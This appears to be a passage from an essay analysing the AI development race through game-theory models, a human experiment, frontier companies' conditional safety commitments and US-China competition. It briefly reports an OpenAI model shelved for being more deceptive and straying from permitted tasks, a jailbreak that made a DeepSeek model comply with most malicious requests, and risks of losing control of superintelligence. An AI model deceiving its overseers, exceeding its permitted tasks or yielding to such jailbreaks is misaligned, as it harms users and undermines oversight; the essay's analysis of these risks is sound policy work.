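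The change from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt does not depend on this feature. In the LessWrong model, it happens when the probability of disaster exceeds the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the loss from a disaster. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. The harm from losing the race does not affect the threshold, because the comparison is between racing alone and nobody racing. One commenter objected that leaders who hope superintelligence will save them from dying of old age may value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

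*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND Corporation paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, found a similar dividing line. In its model, two countries develop AI that can replace people in most mental work, and each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, each country's payoff falls by *c*.

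A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and *x* is a quarter, the gain is 2. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 2 and in a stag hunt when it is above 2. However large *c* is, each country still does better to accelerate if it expects the other to, because one country accelerating is enough to make both lose all of *c*. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise call the race a trust dilemma.

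These models suggest that when a race is more dangerous, a side usually races only if it expects its rival to. The pressure to match a rival therefore remains, even for a side that would gladly hold back.

### What rivals can see

Each side in a stag hunt needs to know what the other is doing. This seems to conflict with Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, but the conflict largely disappears when players can respond to each other.

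Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

Suppose that each firm's profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race, that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and that the risk stays constant however far they get ahead of that research. Slowing down to match safety research then lowers each firm's growth by 5 percentage points a year. Both firms are better off slowing down if racing would bring a yearly risk of disaster above 5 per cent, but even then they may not do it. The economists Fudenberg and Koh found that when the risk is low the firms simply race,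 when it is intermediate either racing or restraint can sustain itself, and when it is high only restraint can. Restraint is harder to keep up if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that starts racing can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

The effect of information therefore depends on what it is about. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their precautions once, and the information they get is about how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see whether a rival is still holding back and can speed up if it is not. A government that wants a safer race might therefore try to make rivals' restraint visible without publishing each one's exact progress, although in practice the same inspection may reveal both.

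In an earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the outcome also depends on trust, because each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops racing. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are sensible. When trust is intermediate, sensible firms may stop at once or race to ruin. When it is high, they are unlikely to race forever. Faster monitoring can make things worse at intermediate trust, because each firm is then tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Unlike the parable, this model doesn't require an actual aggressor, since a strong enough suspicion of one is sufficient for disaster.

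### Grace's Trojan horse

All these models start from assumed payoffs. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, argues that people tend to infer the payoffs from behaviour. AI developers say they are racing and are moving fast, so people conclude that they are in a race. Grace compares the developers to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. However well they play, the event is not a chess tournament, and chess is a bad way to win the prizes. Similarly, AI developers may be hurrying when it is not in their selfish interest.

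Grace compares the supposed race to several cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can. A horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing its neighbours do this does not show a city that it should want the biggest horse in its own square. Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing great risks on others. They also use it to justify not trying to coordinate, since they assume their rivals are bound to race.

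Grace is right that we can't tell from behaviour alone which column of the payoff table applies. But her comparison works best if each horse threatens only the city that takes it in. If the soldiers would go on to sack every city, refusing a horse gives much less protection. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn found a similar effect in a model of competing AI firms. A firm may keep racing even when it expects the technology to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by another firm would hit it anyway, so it may as well try to win. In the same model, if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals slow down too.

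Another reply to Grace is that people act on the payoffs they expect. A government that thinks *C* is 1 will race, even if the true figure is 15. Roussel and colleagues accept this and argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. This is evidence that more people are worried, but not that any government's estimate has passed a threshold. Two of the authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

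The two sides' beliefs about the danger must also be compatible. Suppose that A thinks *C* is 1, B thinks it is 5, and each knows what the other thinks. A will race whatever B does. B would prefer that both paused, but it knows A will race, so it races too. A state that underestimates the danger can therefore have the same effect as the parable's aggressor, even if it doesn't want to conquer anybody. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs a shared view of the risks and a way for each country to check what the other is doing.

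Evidence can at least change what a state believes. The Allies gradually learned that Germany had no atomic bomb, and a state that thinks superintelligence is safe could learn that it is not. But the Allies kept building their own bomb after learning this about Germany, because by then they had other reasons to want it.

### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a game. They paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff, earning 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe development earned 1 and 0.6 respectively.

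Each race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

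Two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 units each. If both always chose unsafe development, they could expect 61 each when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 when it was 60 per cent and 7 when it was 90 per cent. Yet from the second round on, the 338 people in the main analysis chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in each of the other two.

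Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how safely they played. Neither prediction held. The rules may help explain why the higher maximum made so little difference. In a nine-round race with the 90 per cent maximum, a single unsafe move carried a risk of only 10 per cent and was enough to beat a rival who made none.

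The rival's last move mattered more. The odds of a participant choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the rival played unsafe as after the rival played safe. The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. Participants who were behind were more likely to play unsafe when both players had just played safe, but the link was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for both patterns after their main predictions had failed, so a new experiment should test them.

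They also simulated a population in which players tend to switch to whichever strategy earns more. With strong selection, players who were always unsafe prevailed at the lowest risk level. At the middle level, the most common strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. At the highest level, it was to start safe and then copy. Players who copy can spread either restraint or recklessness, so the first move matters a great deal.

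The experiment is a limited test of the parable. Every participant had a rival, so it cannot show how much more safely people would have played without one. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everybody. The players were also strangers who could not make agreements, unlike company heads or governments.

Studies of other kinds of player add little so far. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven versions of AI language models. They found that a model could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race or miscalculate its payoffs, and that presenting the same game differently could change its choices. People have also played Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI that uses cards and dice, since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game supports fears that competition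 will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. But an open-ended game cannot isolate the effect of competition from everything else that happens during play.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a company or a state as a single player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government is also trying to win the next election, which may lead it to favour policies that are bad for the country in the long run. Most of the models also assume that the race ends when somebody wins, though the loser might carry on and build a dangerous AI of its own.

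The players in these models also have few choices. They can go faster or slower, but they cannot protect themselves by other means, as the United States did when it relied on nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Several cautious players also cannot combine against a reckless one, which was the best defence in the example of the ten tribes.

Readers can also misread a race model by blaming all its haste on rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into the discounting of future rewards, the danger that one developer's haste imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Only the contest requires a rival. An impatient company that ignored the harm to outsiders would hurry even without competitors.

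Above all, these models hold the players' aims fixed. They treat enmity and the winner's advantage as constants, although years of racing might increase both. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that drops its precautions and avoids disaster still gets the full value of success. Fixed payoffs cannot represent Schmookler's main fear, which was that a defender would win but no longer want what it had set out to protect. A modeller in 1853 who assumed that Japan's only aim was to stay independent might have predicted its modern army, but probably not its annexation of Korea.

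## AI companies that fear their rivals

Schmookler extends his theory to companies in a part of his book called "The Market as a Power System". He describes the usual argument for free markets as the reverse of his parable. In both, independent actors pursue their own advantage and together produce a result that none of them chose, but Adam Smith expected the result to be good and Schmookler fears it will be bad. Schmookler thinks Smith was largely right about prices and wages, and he defends markets against the Marxist charge that they exploit workers. He objects that buyers and sellers don't pay for things such as dirty air and the needs of people not yet born.

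Schmookler's example is a farmer in Iowa who wants to stop his soil from washing away. If corn sells for $4.10 a bushel and costs $4.00 to grow in the usual way but $4.40 with methods that protect the soil, the careful farmer loses 30 cents on every bushel while his neighbours make 10. He may go bankrupt, and someone with fewer scruples may then buy the farm. This can happen even if every farmer would rather save the soil, because none of them can afford to go first. Schmookler's remedy is a kind of treaty, made through law, that requires every grower to protect the soil, so that the price can rise to cover the cost.

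A market should be easier to escape than a war among tribes. A government can hold all the companies to the same rule. A company that loses may go bankrupt, but its staff can find other jobs or start another company. But companies fail more often than states, as Waltz noted, so selection may work on them faster. Schmookler also warns that wealth buys influence over the people who write the rules, so the strongest competitors can weaken the authority meant to restrain them.

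Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have more room for caution than the farmer, who sells the same corn as his neighbours at a price he can't influence. Their products differ from one another, and investors have been willing to cover their losses for years. Their leaders mostly fear falling behind, and it is much harder to say how much caution a company must give up to avoid that than when a farmer will go broke.

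### Companies founded to stop someone else from winning

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December as a non-profit. The email became public years later, in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

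In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another careful project with good values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough on its own.

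Anthropic took up that last argument. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic reasoned that the worst safety problems may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need to study such models. These cost so much that a company has to sell products to pay for them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company also warned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

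A careful AI company that probably won't come first does most of its good or harm through its effect on its rivals. Suppose five developers are equally likely to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Four would run a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and the fifth, more careful, a 10 per cent risk. The overall risk is 18 per cent if all five compete and 20 per cent if the careful one drops out, so its competing lowers the risk by only 2 percentage points. If a fifth competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds more than 2 points to each developer's risk, the careful company does more harm than good. If instead its research and example bring the other four down from 20 per cent to 15, the overall risk falls to 14 per cent.

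Critics say that fear of rivals has added companies to the race. OpenAI's founders feared Google, and Anthropic's founders thought they could be more careful than OpenAI. In 2023 Musk started another company, xAI, saying he would have preferred a pause but thought it unrealistic. The following year Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, left to start Safe Superintelligence. Each new company raised more money and hired from the same small group of researchers.

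Both sides can cite the events of 2022. Anthropic trained the first version of its model, Claude, that spring but kept it for research instead of releasing it. In November OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google and others rushed to respond. Anthropic released Claude the next March, explaining that the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic did not start the rush, but it held Claude back for less than a year and released it because a rival had released a model first.

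Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the AI race. He is unsure whether being safer than its competitors can justify a company's building such dangerous technology. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he argues that a company that does so must also do everything it can to change the circumstances that supposedly force it to.

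On 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. It wanted leading developers in several countries to pause at the same time, in a way that others could verify, according to The Online Citizen's *Anthropic urges global AI pause as self-improving systems edge closer* (2026). heise online's *Skynet scenario* reports that the company feared less cautious developers could otherwise use the pause to catch up. Days before the proposal, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". In September, the heads of several frontier developers also called for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the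 Public Eye* (2026).

Such calls reveal little about which game the companies think they are playing, because a company could call for a joint pause in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. It would keep to the pause only in a stag hunt, and only if the others did too. The companies' published promises are better evidence, because in some of them the company states what it will do if its rivals are careful and if they are not.

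### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The data company Palantir reportedly took over the work. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They meant competition between countries, but Google's competitors were also pursuing military work. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that several companies that once broadly prohibited military work now do it.

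In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The revision lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce publicly that it was relaxing its requirements, and check that doing so would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

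These conditions limit how far OpenAI can follow a careless rival, but the third is weaker than it looks. Someone who can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model gains little from a second model that gives the same help. Once one developer has dropped a safeguard, each of the others can truthfully say that dropping it too would add little risk. This reasoning works less well for loss of control. If each of five developers independently runs a 3 per cent risk of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does is about 14 per cent. If one developer stopped, that chance would fall by only 2.7 points, so each can call its own contribution small even though the combined risk is very large.

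Anthropic had made the strictest promise. In September 2023 it committed to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, whatever other companies did. It removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In an explanation to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

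The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its promises to delay a model now depend on its competitors. These promises cover "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

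| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | Delay until it is at least as safe as they are |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
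| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from what the policy leaves out, and it describes the situation in the parable. The first row is close to *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The second is what a player in a stag hunt would promise, but its condition is hard to meet. If Anthropic has four competitors and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four are is only 41 per cent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, which competitors have reasons to withhold.

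Anthropic gave up its promise in anticipation of competitive pressure. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others carried on with weak protections, had "not yet arisen". Withdrawing a promise openly has some merit if you expect to break it. But a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and Semafor quotes a board member who wrote that the new policy avoids tying the company to the mast. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, one firm's convincing commitment to caution also slows its rivals. Anthropic lost that possible influence when it withdrew its commitment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

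The policy does make it harder to use rivals as an excuse for taking a risk. If Anthropic judges that the risk from the industry's systems is high, and goes ahead partly because others would anyway, it has to publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. Its board and a separate trust must approve the decision. Most governments have done less before arming against a rival; General Groves, for example, never had to publish his reasons for thinking Germany might still have a bomb.

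### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a statement against Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, though this is the organisers' own count, since Hendrycks directs the Center.

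*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and calls it "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports three charges from the organisers: that Anthropic describes self-improving AI to the public as a danger and to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its promise to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

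The second charge is correct, as anyone can check in the policy itself. The signatories also say that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which is hard to accept, since Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy on its website the day it took effect and discussed the reasons. The range of signatories is impressive but difficult to interpret. Soares wants to stop the race and Guillaume Verdon, another signatory, wants to speed AI up, so they can't both be objecting to the same danger. Some signatories also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

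Constantin quotes Hendrycks as saying that AI companies all fear a company that has come to believe everyone benefits from its dominance. This is close to Schmookler's worry about imitation. A company might at first want influence to make AI safer and later want it for its own sake. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because either would lead the company to raise money, build the best models and try to stay ahead.

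Anthropic had defended itself against a similar attack two months earlier. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned in September and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports that he thought neither company was acting responsibly. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Both could be right, because Anthropic could have stronger safeguards than its rivals and still fall short of what Coxon thought safety required.

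Some of Coxon's former colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, Fortune (2026) reports. In the simple LessWrong model, a risk that high can make the race a stag hunt, so someone with Hubinger's beliefs may want to race only if rivals will race anyway. Anthropic's judgement of its rivals is therefore extremely important.

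### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A customer that can take its business elsewhere may also put pressure on a company. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets with no human in control. The government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the armed forces to sabotage or spying. CounterPunch's *Putting the Calamity Makers in Charge* (2026), a column hostile to Anthropic, likens the label to excommunication. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

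Within hours of the break, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the department's classified networks. Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If OpenAI's limits are as firm as Anthropic's, Anthropic lost business by refusing, but the standard did not drop. If they are looser, the department got what it wanted by changing supplier, much as it had after Google left Project Maven. Outsiders can't tell which is true without seeing the full contract and how the department applies it.

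Anthropic could afford a refusal that would have bankrupted Schmookler's farmer. Its Defense Department contract, signed in 2025, was worth at most $200 million, and by June 2026 Bloomberg Government put the company's value at $965 billion. The label put more than the contract at risk, since it could also drive away companies that supply the armed forces. Anthropic also continued to do security work. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that it had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations.

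Schmookler's remedy for markets relies on a government above the companies to protect values that competition would destroy. But in this dispute, the government demanded fewer limits. It also has rivals of its own, with no authority above them.

### When developers held back

Companies have sometimes kept a finished model from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was unusually good at hacking. Instead, it offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to EM360Tech, Anthropic announced a major expansion of the programme on 2 June. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

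The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Anthropic therefore had time to be careful, and it used about two months of it. The company also gave up much less by restricting the model than it would have by pausing, because it could keep training new models and take credit for its caution. Defenders still got a head start they would not have had if Anthropic had sold the model without restrictions.

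OpenAI faced closer competition when, in September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world.

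OpenAI gave up perhaps six weeks and stayed near the front of the race. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and a deceptive model might have driven customers away, so some of this caution, though real, may also have been good business. This suggests that caution is less of a competitive disadvantage when buyers can notice the danger themselves. They are much more likely to notice that a model lies about its work than to notice a small chance that a later model will escape control.

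Caution can also spread from one company to another. In October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations also publish independently, but OpenAI sets the scope of the work with them and may ask them to delay publication.

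The order of events doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic. A month is a short time to negotiate four agreements, so OpenAI may have started first even though it announced second. But METR works with both companies and can tell each what the other has accepted, which makes it easier for a safeguard to spread. Using outside evaluators is also a small sacrifice compared with stopping, and investors and officials can easily see whether a company uses them.

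The safety frameworks themselves are a clearer precedent. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to publish such documents. Exceptions for careless rivals also spread. OpenAI wrote one into its framework, and ten months later Anthropic made its promises to delay depend on competitors.

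GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that the frameworks served as a foundation for the European Union's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. These laws turned a voluntary practice into something like the treaty Schmookler wanted for his farmers, and they now cover developers that might never have copied the practice. California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but largely lets each developer decide what would make it stop.

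## The United States and China

Governments fear their rivals too, and American officials and AI companies regularly cite China as a reason to build faster or regulate less. For the parable to apply, at least one country must be seeking the power to dominate the other, which then has to match it. If Schmookler is right, the contest should also be making the two states more alike.

### The argument that democracies must win

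The argument starts from the idea that AI will soon do most of the research needed to build better AI. The leader's progress would then speed up, and a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect the leader to turn better AI into better weapons, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's forces, and missile defences good enough to stop nuclear retaliation. The leader could then shut down every other AI programme by force or threat. Supporters conclude that if one country is going to have that much power, it should be a democracy.

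Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in a series of essays in June 2024. He wanted the United States to get so far ahead that China would agree to follow American rules on safety and non-proliferation. In return, the United States would leave China alone and share the benefits. He also thought a country with a large lead could use some of that time to make its AI safe. Later that year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

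Officials have used similar language. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in March 2026 referred to a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance". The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if the United States doesn't win in AI, "then it's game over" (quoted in Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

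The fullest recent version is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which relies less on a single decisive victory. It points out that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, hack foreign companies and watch ethnic minorities in Xinjiang. Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and powerful AI may remove that need. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic wants the United States to tighten chip export controls and stop Chinese developers from training on American models' outputs. It thinks these steps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

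Anthropic also argues that a large lead would make AI safer, because developers in a close race are more likely to skip precautions. It says that as of 2025 only 3 of China's 13 top AI developers had published any safety evaluations. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but they are little evidence of which country would be more careful with superintelligence.

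Anthropic would benefit commercially from measures that hold back its Chinese competitors. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of treating its views on China as articles of faith. Still, researchers have extensively documented the Chinese government's surveillance of its own citizens in Xinjiang, and this surveillance gives others a reason to worry about that government having the best AI. It remains uncertain whether the government is racing to build superintelligence.

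### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed and promoted the story of a race to superintelligence (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He thinks it plausible that AI could give one country a lasting lead, but argues that China is not known to be pursuing one through superintelligence. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) had already warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely, although they accepted that it partly reflected real changes in strategy, including China's.

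In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with core AI industries worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year, then about $150 billion. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and called for both military and civilian uses. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrated on getting AI into factories, laboratories, hospitals and public services. It set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but set no date for superintelligence.

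China also appears to invest less in AI than the United States. Bank of America analysts estimated that China would invest 600 to 700 billion yuan in AI in 2025, or roughly $84 to $98 billion, more than half of it from the government. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together made more than $300 billion in capital investments that year, much of it for AI. But China might have spent more if it could have bought the chips, so the gap does not measure how much its leaders want to win.

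Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. In their view, neither the American nor the Chinese government is imposing the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons. Chinese companies have published many of their models for anyone to download, which would be strange if the government thought those models could decide a war. However, Anthropic reports that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models private, and Alibaba's chief executive has named artificial general intelligence as the company's main goal. A Chinese company may therefore be trying to build such AI without a state programme, much as American companies are.

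Public statements are limited evidence, since the Soviet Union signed a ban on germ weapons while expanding its programme to make them. But American scientists in 1942 assumed that Germany was pursuing a bomb because they would have done so in its place, and they were wrong. Anyone who infers that China is racing to superintelligence mainly from what American companies are doing reasons the same way.

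Ferguson, a historian, thinks the race is real and considers how it looks from Beijing. The United States has better chips and models, and it has announced it wants dominance. It also used AI to choose targets in its 2026 war with Iran, though press reports probably exaggerated how much AI contributed. He calls Chinese fears rational and compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He thinks China might respond by seizing control of trade with Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. He wants the two governments to negotiate limits instead.

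On this account, each country sees the other as the aggressive tribe. China has threatened to take Taiwan by force, so its neighbours have good reason to fear its army, whatever China thinks about superintelligence. But a Chinese official who reads American plans for dominance has reason to fear the United States too. So far this looks more like a security dilemma than the parable, but it could still become the race that American advocates describe. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to join if it comes to believe the United States is racing to dominate it.

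### Whether winning would defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence but argue that they are reasons not to race. They assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, care most about survival and understand what superintelligence could do. The advantage would be decisive only if the leading country's military power jumped too quickly for rivals to keep up and it could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

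If China believed this, it would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping that a limited strike would not start a nuclear war. This danger would not arise if China failed to understand what was at stake, but the argument assumes that it does. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but one this large would be very hard to hide. China might also decide not to attack because it expected to win, but then the contest would be close and the United States could not count on victory.

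An American government that avoided war would still have to control a hastily built AI capable of defeating a superpower's armed forces. If it managed that, the people in charge of the AI would have so much power at home that elections and courts might no longer restrain them. If the United States had an 80 per cent chance of getting past each of the three dangers of war, loss of control and the end of its democracy, its chance of getting past them all would be about 51 per cent.

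The argument is much weaker against seeking only a modest lead. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Anthropic says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest. Such a contest would make a Chinese attack less likely, but it would also make a lead of a year or two less valuable. Anyone who argues that the lead will decide everything has to explain why China would not try to prevent it.

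Rendall and colleagues organise their case around three risks: the United States might lose the race, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of superintelligence. They are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that China would attack to stop a project. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and neither country would readily bomb a nuclear power over computers that seem harmless. They think war is more likely to start through miscalculation. AI capabilities are even harder to assess than hidden missiles, so each side might enter a crisis over Taiwan believing it would win.

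They also question Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a lead on safety. A country with a lead has time to be careful but may not use it, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people want. Competitors could also steal the leader's methods, which would make the lead shorter than it looks.

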